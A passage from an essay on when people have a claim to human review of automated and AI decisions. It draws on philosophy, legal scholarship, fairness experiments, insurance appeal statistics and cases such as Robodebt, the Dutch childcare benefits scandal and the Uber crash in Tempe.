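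California's opt-out comes closer, because it can stop the tool before it starts. The business must also explain how it will decide about people who opt out, a requirement that the California Privacy Protection Agency added after members of the public suggested it. However, the rules may have a gap. They don't treat a tool as automated if a person is sufficiently involved, so a business might argue that it can honour an opt-out by showing the same tool's output to a reviewer.

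Human review must also be an option that people can realistically choose. If an hour of an underwriter's time costs the bank £40, the bank could charge that amount to an applicant who refuses automated scoring, and she would still have a choice. An interest rate five percentage points higher would cost her about £400 in the first year on an £8,000 loan, and most people would agree to be scored instead. A six-week wait could have the same effect on someone who needs the loan to fix a broken boiler.

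Some places cannot offer a human reading as an alternative. Tanzanian clinics use the tuberculosis software largely because they lack radiologists, so a patient who refuses it may get no reading at all. It would be wrong to withhold screening until a radiologist arrives, but also wrong to call the patient's agreement a free choice. It is still worth telling him that software does the reading, because he then has a reason to come back and ask for a laboratory test if he keeps coughing after a clear result.

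### Permission from everybody at once

When people can't refuse an AI system, some other kind of permission has to justify it. Stone and Mittelstadt consider public reason, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. They find it too general for most questions about AI. Reasonable people disagree, for example, about how many harmless defendants a risk tool may label dangerous to catch one more who will reoffend.

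Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives everyone equal influence over the rules. Voters wouldn't have to design models. A parliament decides who may sell insurance and on what conditions, and insurers set premiums within those limits. It could likewise decide whether child protection agencies may use risk scores, and leave the modelling to experts. Voters would need clear proposals, free elections and ways to contest what their representatives do. Stone and Mittelstadt concede that money and education give some people more influence than others, but answer that legitimacy is a matter of degree.

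Collective permission can also cover risks to people who never use a system. If software misses a case of tuberculosis, the patient may infect other passengers on a bus. Nobody can ask every passenger for consent, but passengers can vote for a government that authorises the software and limits how many cases it may miss.

An equal vote doesn't protect people who are always outvoted, though. Suppose one voter in ten claims a certain benefit, and the other nine support an AI fraud check that wrongly stops payments to 2 per cent of claimants. Every voter has the same influence, but the mistakes affect only the minority who claim the benefit.

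Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. One of its risk models treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Parliament had passed the benefits law but hadn't voted on the model. A vote might have given the model more democratic authorisation, but parents without Dutch citizenship would have had no part in electing the members who approved it, because they couldn't vote in national elections.

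Stone and Mittelstadt don't discuss this objection, though their theory contains part of an answer. They keep public reason for constitutional essentials, such as equal basic rights, which would limit what a majority can authorise. A court could then strike down a model that penalises foreigners, but probably not an ordinary fraud check with a 2 per cent error rate. Claimants would therefore also need a say in setting the acceptable error rate and a quick way to get their payments restarted.

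A majority also has a weaker case for overriding a refusal that does little harm to others. If 100 of the lender's 10,000 applicants ask for a decision without AI, and each decision takes an hour, the lender needs 100 more hours of underwriters' time. The case is stronger when a parent refuses a risk score, because that refusal may leave a child in danger.

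## Does a person have a claim to a human decision even if the machine is more accurate?

Suppose a council stops housing benefit for anyone who has been away from home for more than thirteen weeks without good reason. Its AI system compares meter readings with bank records and finds that one claimant's flat has been empty for sixteen weeks. This usually means the tenant has moved out, but this claimant had moved into the flat of a neighbour who died, to look after the neighbour's two children until their aunt could come from abroad. Neither the people who wrote the rule nor those who built the system had thought of such a case.

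The system is wrong in 2 per cent of its decisions, while the council's caseworkers, deciding without it, are wrong in 6 per cent. The claimant doesn't object to AI as such and just wants a person to hear why he was away, so an argument from prior permission doesn't help him.

### Facts that nobody anticipated

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends the wish for a human decision by appealing to individual justice. This is the idea that each case needs to be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can provide this kind of justice. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought that general rules can't always deal rightly with human behaviour, and German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

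Binns explains in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) why a more detailed model can still leave out relevant facts about a person. A model describes each person by a set of features and gives the same result to everyone who shares them. If a council adds "caring for a relative" to those features, it will help many carers, but not a claimant who looks after a neighbour's children. A human decision-maker can consider information the model never had and reasons that nobody listed in advance.

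The argument has three premises: the claimant's reason is relevant to whether he should get the money, no set of rules can list every such reason beforehand, and only a person can weigh a reason that nobody foresaw. The first two are easy to accept here, because the rule makes an exception for "good reason" without defining it.

The third has held up less well because Binns was writing about models with a fixed set of inputs. A current language model can process the claimant's letter, generate a question about when the aunt is due, and take into account the purpose of the thirteen-week rule. It still generalises from its training text, but a caseworker who believes the letter is also relying on the many others she has read.

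People do act on facts outside the data, but not every unusual decision reflects careful judgment. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compares bail decisions with the simple decision rules that best fit the court's records, and identifies some decisions that no reasonable rule based on those records could explain. In one case, the paperwork showed that the judge knew about pending charges missing from the dataset. In another, somebody seems to have marked the wrong type of bond.

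Binns himself acknowledges that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that some people may get more of it than others. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for elites' access to human attention while algorithms handle everyone else, such as human review of social media posts for a select few. A council could create the same privilege on a small scale by looking again only at the files of people who write a good letter or know a councillor.

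### Huq's alternative

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) denies that cases like Catherine Taylor's justify a general right to a human decision. Huq uses the example of Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. A conscientious official looked into the result and found the error. Huq doesn't dispute that this was good, but he thinks we should judge a system by all the wrong decisions it produces, not by one person's case.

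Huq argues that machines usually make fewer mistakes than people in high-volume predictions, and that adding a person can increase the number of mistakes. His example is the federal sentencing guidelines, which the US Supreme Court made advisory instead of binding in 2005. He treats the guidelines as a very simple algorithm and the judges' new discretion as a human check on it. After the ruling, sentencing differences between judges rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

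His argument is powerful when applied to the council. Suppose 20 of 10,000 claimants have a good reason that nobody anticipated, and the system gets all 20 wrong while caseworkers get them all right. Among the other 9,980, the system makes 180 mistakes and the caseworkers make 600. Giving everybody a human decision would correct the 20 decisions but produce 420 more wrong ones for the other claimants, who also have a claim to justice.

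The council could combine the two by letting the system decide and having someone read the letters of the few hundred people who object. That would find most of the 20 and leave most other decisions alone, provided the reviewers don't overturn too many correct ones. Huq warns that reviewing only one kind of decision will spread the remaining errors unevenly. Here the council would correct more wrongful refusals than wrongful payments, which seems acceptable for a benefit that keeps people housed.

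Huq also doubts that human decisions are more dignified. A welfare claimant may have to expose his private life to a powerful stranger who judges him in a hurry or dislikes him. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Some benefits claimants would surely prefer a machine for the same reason, while others would find it insulting to explain a death to one. Dignity is therefore a clearer reason to give people a choice than to favor either kind of decision-maker.

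Huq says that nobody has a right to mercy, because mercy is discretionary. That would defeat the claimant's case if the thirteen-week rule had no exceptions. But the rule has one, so the claimant is asking the council to apply the law rather than to show mercy.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. He leaves the details of privacy, equality and due process to later work. This right would probably have helped Taylor, and others with faulty records who never found a conscientious official. It wouldn't help the man with the empty flat, because a system that is wrong in 2 per cent of cases may be as good as anyone can make it and still stop his benefit.

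Yet Huq also says that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, at least for the foreseeable future. Whether caring for a dead neighbour's children is a good reason to be away is an ethical question, so Huq's own view seems to require that a person decide this case. He and Binns mainly disagree about how often such questions arise. Most benefits disputes are probably about plain facts, such as whether anyone lives in the flat.

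### What it takes to contest a decision

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They would add this right to the advance checks on whole systems that most American proposals favour. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, one existing scheme they study, a credit card company must normally investigate a charge that a customer disputes in writing and settle the matter within two billing cycles. The customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. Private companies can therefore handle challenges in large numbers.

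Like any fair procedure, a useful challenge includes notice, reasons, a chance to answer, and someone able to change the result. Software can give notice without a human by sending the claimant a letter on time.

Whether people need a human decision-maker to get reasons for a decision is a harder question. AI can explain a decision in plain words, in the claimant's own language, and answer questions at any hour, but its explanation may have little to do with what determined the result. Officials also give reasons that aren't their real ones. With software, though, an adviser can run the case again with an absence of twelve weeks, if the council allows it, and see whether the result changes, which nobody can do with a caseworker.

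AI can also record a claimant's account and ask sensible follow-up questions. A person may still do this better for someone who is distressed, confused or afraid of computers. For everyone else, what matters is that the decision-maker considers their answers.

The council could even let software restore the payments. But if the model that stopped them also decides the appeal, it may repeat its mistake, as may a different model trained on similar data. Deciding the case of the neighbour's children also means deciding what counts as a "good reason", which in effect sets policy for the next person who does something similar. A model might well make the better decision, but an official can take responsibility for the policy and defend it to councillors or a judge.

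A person's claim to a human decision is strongest where a rule leaves a value judgment open, and it rests more on the official's authority than on any special insight. The claim is weak where the only question is factual, such as whether a flat was empty. Adams-Prassl (2026) makes a broader criticism in *The Right to a Human Decision*. He examines the motives for the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to foster human agency by other means.

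Challenging a decision can also help other people. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a dispute about one decision can uncover a systemwide error. But the agency has to look for the cause. It could instead correct only Taylor's record and leave the faulty background check in use.

### People who only appear to decide

A human at the end of the process is little help in contesting a decision she can't change. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human influences the decision from whether one appears to, a distinction people often miss.

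| | A person can influence the decision | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| A person appears to be involved | A judge in a courtroom | A clerk who can only repeat the computer's answer |
| The process looks automatic | Content moderators working out of sight | An openly automated lottery |

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who tells a driver that he can't register his car because his proof of insurance is on his phone and the rules require paper. Because he is talking to a person, he may think a good argument or a moving story will help, but she has no authority to make an exception. They call this a "bait-and-switch", which calms people without giving them any recourse. It also makes it harder for the public to see what has been automated and to decide whether it should be.

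*De la pantomime du contrôle humain* (Guillaud, 2026) retells a more recent story from the researcher Antonio Aloisi. An airline's algorithm had sold too many tickets for his flight. Two seats were free, and the staff gave them to the first two people on the waiting list without considering anyone's circumstances. First come, first served is a defensible rule, and an airport desk is a bad place to compare a funeral with a job interview. But passengers who thought the staff could make such comparisons were wasting their time. The same mistake can be much worse for a benefits claimant, who may tell his story to a clerk with no power to help and miss the deadline for a real appeal.

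A plan for unemployment appeals in Nevada is harder to classify. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), AI would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would sign if she agreed. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Unlike the clerk, the referee has the power to change the result. But if she disagrees, she has to revise the document and the agency investigates the discrepancy, so agreeing is much easier. Five minutes might be enough if she conducted the hearing herself, but otherwise she can hardly read a long transcript in that time.

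Brennan-Marquez and colleagues don't think it is always bad to involve a human who has no power over the decision. Many people believe that a doctor should deliver a fatal prognosis in person, even if a machine produced it. Her presence is a kindness, and it does no harm as long as the patient doesn't think the doctor can change the prediction.

### Accountability and empathy

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) look for other reasons to keep a person involved. Their article on the EU's AI Act, which shares the title *Better together?* with the Colorado trial, links human oversight to fairness through accountability and empathy, as well as through preventing discrimination.

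Their argument from accountability is that AI has no legal personality, so it can't compensate a victim, and the threat of a penalty doesn't deter it. A human overseer gives the law someone to hold responsible. However, the council also has legal personality, and it can repay the claimant whether or not anyone read his file. The argument is therefore a stronger reason for making organisations liable for their systems than for putting a reviewer on every case. Corrêa and colleagues note that the AI Act doesn't set rules on liability, although the duties it assigns will affect who has to answer for a bad decision.

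To explain empathy, they describe a teacher whose student keeps doing badly. She talks to him instead of assuming he is lazy, and learns, for instance, that he has a learning disability or looks after his siblings. She then extends his deadlines or finds him support. They consider this fairer than applying the same standard to everyone, because it gives him a real chance to succeed.

The example is a good one, but more than empathy helped the student. The teacher also saw him regularly, had time to talk and could change his deadlines. A reviewer with ten minutes and a stranger's file has few of these advantages. A chatbot could ask the same questions, and if the school let it move deadlines, the student would get his extension whether or not the chatbot felt any empathy. Corrêa and colleagues themselves conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these aims. For example, the Act doesn't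 specify how long oversight should last.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) would regard such a chatbot as a poor substitute, because they think judging people involves moral and emotional considerations that algorithms may never handle. Nobody can test that prediction yet. They also argue that automated decisions tend to rely too heavily on what is easy to count, which changes the nature of the decision. The council's rule depended on whether the claimant still lived in his flat and had a good reason to be away, but the system measured whether anyone was using the electricity.

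### What people consider fair

In the interviews and experiments reported in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), people worried that algorithmic decisions were arbitrary, undignified and based on generalisations. Many would presumably agree that the claimant should have a person to talk to. Newer experiments show how much this matters to people.

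In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked them to choose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and which safeguards it included. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that people chose a system.

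| Change | Effect on choice |
|---|---|
| A person decides after suggestions from AI, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 points |
| AI screens applicants and a person decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Human appeal after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
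| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

Participants didn't value an appeal more when the system made more mistakes, as they should have if they wanted it only to correct mistakes. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that applicants value procedure partly for its own sake. That may be right, but participants learned only that an appeal was available, not how often it worked, and they may not have considered how the system's features affected one another. They also said which system they preferred, which isn't quite the same as saying which was fairer.

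Beliefs about accuracy also affect how fair people think a decision is. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described government decisions about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People rated machine predictions with high human involvement as the fairest and full automation as the least fair, partly because they thought the decisions differed in accuracy. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people also considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. Some of the preference for humans may therefore fade as people learn how accurate AI has become, though the American job seekers cared about human involvement even when they knew the error rate.

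Perceived fairness also depends on the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2018 American experiment in which people judged humans and algorithms about equally fair at assigning work and scheduling, but thought algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating employees.

People sometimes prefer a machine's decision to a human's. In a survey experiment that Theo Araujo and colleagues reported in 2020, 958 Dutch adults often rated specific decisions by AI as highly as those of human experts, or higher. The same year, Frank Marcinkowski and colleagues found that 304 students at a German university considered algorithmic admissions fairer than human ones. Rejected borrowers in a 2022 study, which Wang and colleagues cite, cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who did it. These results come from particular groups and imagined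 decisions, but they weaken the claim that the public wants a human to decide.

None of these studies can show which decisions were fair. In experiments from 1990, the psychologist Allan Lind and his colleagues found that people thought a process was fairer if they could state their views, even when it was too late to change the decision. A sympathetic clerk with no power to save anyone's benefit could therefore still raise the council's satisfaction scores.

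Public opinion can still be a reason to pass a law. Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the ways advocates have justified new human rights, alongside moral claims and an analysis of the problem. But following public opinion can also leave people worse off. Huq mentions that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding dangerous water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city let people choose where to dig, and they found far fewer dangerous pipes per hole.

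## Who bears the harms that review leaves in place?

The claimant who looked after his neighbour's children can write to the council, and an official who reads his letter can restart his payments. Other people whose benefit the system wrongly stops may get no help from a human appeal, because they don't know that they can object or lack the time or the English to do it.

Suppose an insurer's AI system wrongly denies treatment to 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 20 per cent of them appeal, and in group B, 5 per cent do. Reviewers treat both groups alike and reverse 80 per cent of the denials they look at. Group A wins 160 of its 200 appeals, so 840 of its members still go without treatment. Group B wins 40 of its 50 appeals, which leaves 960 without treatment.

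Both groups are better off than they would be with no appeals, so abolishing appeals would help nobody. But the system made the same number of mistakes in each group, and after the appeals group B has 120 more people without treatment. If N people in each group suffer a wrongful denial, a share a of them appeal, and a share s of the appeals succeed, the number still harmed is:

N(1 − as)

The gap between the groups is N × s × the difference in their appeal rates, so it widens as reviewers get better. If reviewers decided every appeal correctly, 800 people in group A and 950 in group B would still be wrongly denied, a gap of 150. To close the gap, the insurer has to either raise group B's appeal rate or review denials that nobody has appealed.

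### How few people appeal

American health insurers publish unusually good figures on appeals, though these cover denials of every kind and don't separate out those involving AI. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research group, covers plans that people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19 per cent. Patients appealed at least 263,000 denials, about 0.3 per cent. (The 5 per cent for group B is what Cigna expected for its automated denials.) Insurers upheld their decision in about two thirds of the appeals, so they reversed roughly one denial in 900. Many patients who lose can take the case to an independent reviewer, but only about 4 per cent did.

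Most of those 85 million denials probably weren't worth contesting. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5 per cent were that the treatment wasn't medically necessary. A claim still counts as denied if the doctor later files a new one and the insurer pays it.

Denials of prior authorisation, the approval that insurers require before some treatments, matter more to patients because a patient who is denied may never get the treatment. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 figures from the largest insurers. The table shows them alongside results from a 2023 KFF survey that asked people whether they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

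| Type of insurance | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned | People who knew of the outside appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (private plans within Medicare, the public scheme mainly for over-65s) | 12% | 67% | 58% (everyone in Medicare) |
| Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% | 45% (everyone in Medicaid) |
| Marketplace (bought by the patient) | 18% | 43% | 34% |

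People with Marketplace plans had the most requests denied, won the fewest appeals and knew the least about their rights. They may have won less often because their insurers' denials were better founded. Another possible reason is that Medicare Advantage plans must automatically send any appeal they reject to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives plans a reason to look harder at the first appeal. If so, the requirement also helps patients who would have given up after losing once, though not those who never appeal.

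Insurers don't have to publish how many of the 2025 denials people appealed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that people appealed 11.5 per cent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials, so about 91 per cent of all denials stood in full. That reversal rate can't be applied to the denials nobody appealed, because patients and doctors choose their strongest cases to appeal, and some win only because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. Insurers would have to re-examine a random sample of unappealed denials to learn how many were wrong.

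These figures don't show which patients appealed. Awareness of appeals is a poor substitute for that information, since people on Medicaid, who are poorer, knew more about outside appeals than people with Marketplace plans. The clearest evidence of unequal use comes from property tax. The economists Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard found that minority homeowners in Cook County, which includes Chicago, were less likely than others to appeal their home's valuation. Those who did appeal were less likely to win, and those who won typically got a smaller reduction. The example of the two groups may therefore understate the unfairness, because in it reviewers treat all appeals alike.

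### A year's reviews in a week

Australia's welfare department ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to November 2019. It compared the income that people had declared while on benefits with what their employers had told the tax office, and demanded money back where the figures seemed to differ. People often cite the scheme as proof that automated decisions need a human check, although the software did simple arithmetic and was hardly AI. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) approved compensation for the victims and put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. He also noted many documented deaths connected with the debts.

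The arithmetic was wrong because benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, while the department often had only a total for the year. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. The system averages her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, counts her as having earned A$500 in each fortnight she was on benefits, and requires her to repay some of those benefits.

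*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the overview of the public inquiry's report. Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, picking the largest and most suspicious discrepancies. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the discrepancy, required the employer to supply pay details. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to prove the figures wrong. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. When someone didn't reply, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the system averaged their income and raised a debt.

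The inquiry found "no meaningful human intervention" in how this online phase calculated debts and notified people of them, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). The lawyer Raymond Sun describes the report's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop" in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

Sun's summary is only half right. In 2015, before the online system existed, the department ran a manual version in which staff still relied on the employers' figures to raise a debt if the person didn't respond. Officers who followed that rule would have repeated the mistake in every case like the student's, but more slowly. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, four years of averaging could have produced at most about 80,000 wrongful debts, far fewer than 433,000. So the averaging made the debts wrong, and removing the staff greatly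 increased their number. The earlier officers had protected people because they could ask the employer for the real figures instead of using an average.

Some people outside the department caught the mistake. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, cancelled a number of debts because an average can't prove what somebody earned. The department complied in those cases but kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The national ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 and reported that it raised accurate debts based on the available information.

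After two Federal Court cases in 2019, the government cancelled or refunded debts that relied on averaging, whether or not the person had appealed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, and a body with the power to audit such systems. It also recommended that the department bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. These last two recommendations could matter more than adding another reviewer, because they make it harder to correct one person's debt without changing the rule behind it.

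Compensation again depends on people coming forward. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the A$475 million approved in June 2026 goes only to eligible people who registered by 15 May. SBS reports about 125,000 claimants, equal to 29 per cent of the number of people who received unlawful debts.

### Officials who applied the rule by hand

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal harmed the same kind of people but had a different cause. Over more than a decade, the tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or demanded that they repay benefits they had been entitled to. The government has since recognised about 40,000 of them as victims. Many had low incomes or a migrant background, and some lost their homes or jobs.

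In the Dutch childcare benefits case, people were involved at every stage. The risk model, which counted a lack of Dutch citizenship against applicants, only selected applications for staff to examine. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff got no explanation of why the model had selected a case. But staff could see the parents' documents, and parents could object and then go to court.

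The staff and the courts both applied the "all or nothing" rule. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and a mother who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove she had paid the last few hundred euros of her share could be required to return the full €10,000. An official who studied her file for an hour might have understood what had happened and still demanded all of it. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could ask for less.

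A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned a month later. Officials had some choice despite the rule. Sandra Palmen, an in-house lawyer, had written in 2017 that the tax authority had acted unlawfully towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but managers set her advice aside.

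Requiring human review would have changed little in the Netherlands, where it was already mandatory. The rule was harsh to every parent, but the model did separate harm by determining who came under suspicion, which meant the rule was applied more often to parents without Dutch citizenship.

### When every lender uses the same system

A wrongful refusal from one lender is often only a nuisance, because the applicant can try another. She can't escape the mistake that way if the next lender uses the same system.

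Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three refuse a given person is 0.05³, so only about one person in the 10,000 gets no loan. If all three use the same system and data, they refuse the same 500 people. Each lender's error rate and the total of 1,500 wrongful refusals are the same in both cases, but in the second case the refusals all fall on 500 people, who get no loan.

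*Picking on the Same Person*, a 2022 paper by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, compared how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the failures were independent. Systems trained on the same data failed the same people more often. The results were more mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose model, so systems from the same supplier don't always make the same mistakes.

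Employers may lose out as well. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate shared algorithm. They showed that both firms may rationally choose the algorithm and yet make worse hires overall than if both had kept their own evaluators, because the second firm to hire gets no independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

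Human reviewers can supply that fresh opinion. If each lender's reviewer independently catches 60 per cent of the wrongful refusals, the chance that all three miss the same one is 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, and the number of people with no loan falls from 500 to 32. The case for review is then stronger than it looks from any single lender's figures. But if the reviewers see the same score and the same short list of reasons, they may all miss the same cases, leaving 200 people without a loan. The lung pathologists tended to struggle with the slides that the AI got wrong, which suggests that the real number lies between 32 and 200.

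None of the three reviewers can see the pattern. A British credit file shows that other lenders have searched it, but not whether they refused the application. The third reviewer may even see two recent searches as a sign of financial trouble. The company that supplies the system to all three lenders could identify the people the system repeatedly marks down, if its contracts let it keep the data. A regulator that collected the lenders' records could also identify them.

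### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The standard example is the death of Elaine Herzberg. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the car made a mistake. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software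 was driving. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, concluded that the probable cause was that Vasquez was looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to guard against the complacency that sets in when automation usually works. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

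Vasquez bore some of the blame, because the investigators thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash. But Uber had assigned her to sit alone and watch for something that almost never happens, a task that people are known to do badly. Penalizing her gave the next operator a reason to put her phone away, but it didn't add a second operator or make the car able to brake for a pedestrian.

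Watching for rare errors is also tiring. A 2008 research review by the psychologist Joel Warm and two colleagues is titled *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. When the Australian department's online system failed, managers had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries about debts that shouldn't have existed. The inquiry recommended more social workers to support both the staff and the public. A deployer that counts only the hours it saves will miss these burdens.

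Companies can also shift liability to each other. Suppose a vendor sells the lender its scoring system for £100,000 a year, caps its liability at one year's fee and requires the lender to have a person check every output. If the system wrongly refuses thousands of people, the vendor owes the lender at most £100,000, and may argue that it owes nothing because the reviewers should have noticed. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*.

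*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a September report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, finds that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, which are often less powerful and not best placed to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) adds that the laws that could apply to AI mostly apply at the point of deployment. The committee wants a new act with duties for every company in the supply chain, scaled to its role and the seriousness of the risk. It also says that having a human in the loop doesn't by itself count as meaningful involvement. The government's reply was due by 14 November, but according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), it missed the date.

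The committee's argument is strongest for mistakes that only the developer can see or repair, such as when three lenders all refuse the same 500 people, and weaker for choices the deployer makes. The lender in the running example set its own 10 per cent limit and decided how many minutes its reviewers get, and a large bank may well be more powerful than the start-up that sold it the software. If the developer had to pay for everything, the bank would have less reason to buy carefully or to staff its appeals desk.

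### Harms that leave no file

Some harms never reach a reviewer because no decision about a particular person causes them. The committee's report gives the example of software that scans faces in public places without people's consent. Suppose the police scan 50,000 shoppers in a day and the software reports ten matches. An officer can check all ten and release anybody the software has confused with a suspect. The software also scanned the other 49,990 people, and some may stay away from the next protest because of it, but the officer has no match to review for them.

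Reviewing individual decisions also doesn't protect people who lose work to AI. When a publisher starts using AI to translate its manuals, its translators stop getting work without anyone having rejected them individually. If the lender replaces thirty underwriters with ten reviewers, those reviewers can check every loan carefully without helping the twenty people who lost their jobs. Whether these changes are worth the harm is a question for employers, unions and parliaments, which can make decisions about the system as a whole.

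### Compared with what?

People also distribute harm unequally without AI. The social workers in Colorado investigated Black children nearly twice as often as others when they had no score, and the Dutch "all or nothing" rule didn't depend on a computer. Patients who struggle to appeal an algorithm's denial would struggle just as much to appeal a clerk's. So an unequal result doesn't by itself count against a deployment, because the old way may have been worse. This defense doesn't apply to Robodebt, because the department already had a fairer method and gave it up to save money.

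A lender could settle the question for its own system by randomly assigning applications, for several months, to underwriters alone, the AI alone, or the AI with reviewers, with the same right of appeal in all three groups. To estimate how many wrongful refusals remained after appeals, including those nobody contested, it would have to lend to a small random sample of the people it had refused and see who repaid. The lender would lose some money to defaults.

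The lender should report the results by group as well as in total. Suppose they look like this:

| Wrongful refusals left after appeals | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters alone | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| AI with reviewers | 120 | 330 | 450 |

The total falls by a quarter, and the lender could truthfully advertise that. But 30 more people in group B go without a loan than before, while group A gets all the benefit. Some would accept this because 150 fewer people suffer a mistake. Others would say group B shouldn't be made worse off so that group A can gain, especially if the lender could spend part of its savings on checking group B's refusals without waiting for an appeal. The trial can't settle this disagreement, but without it neither side would know that the two groups were affected differently.

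## What makes review effective, and what needs other safeguards?

A trial like that can show the lender whether its reviewers help, but if they don't, it can't show why. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions, which help to find the cause.

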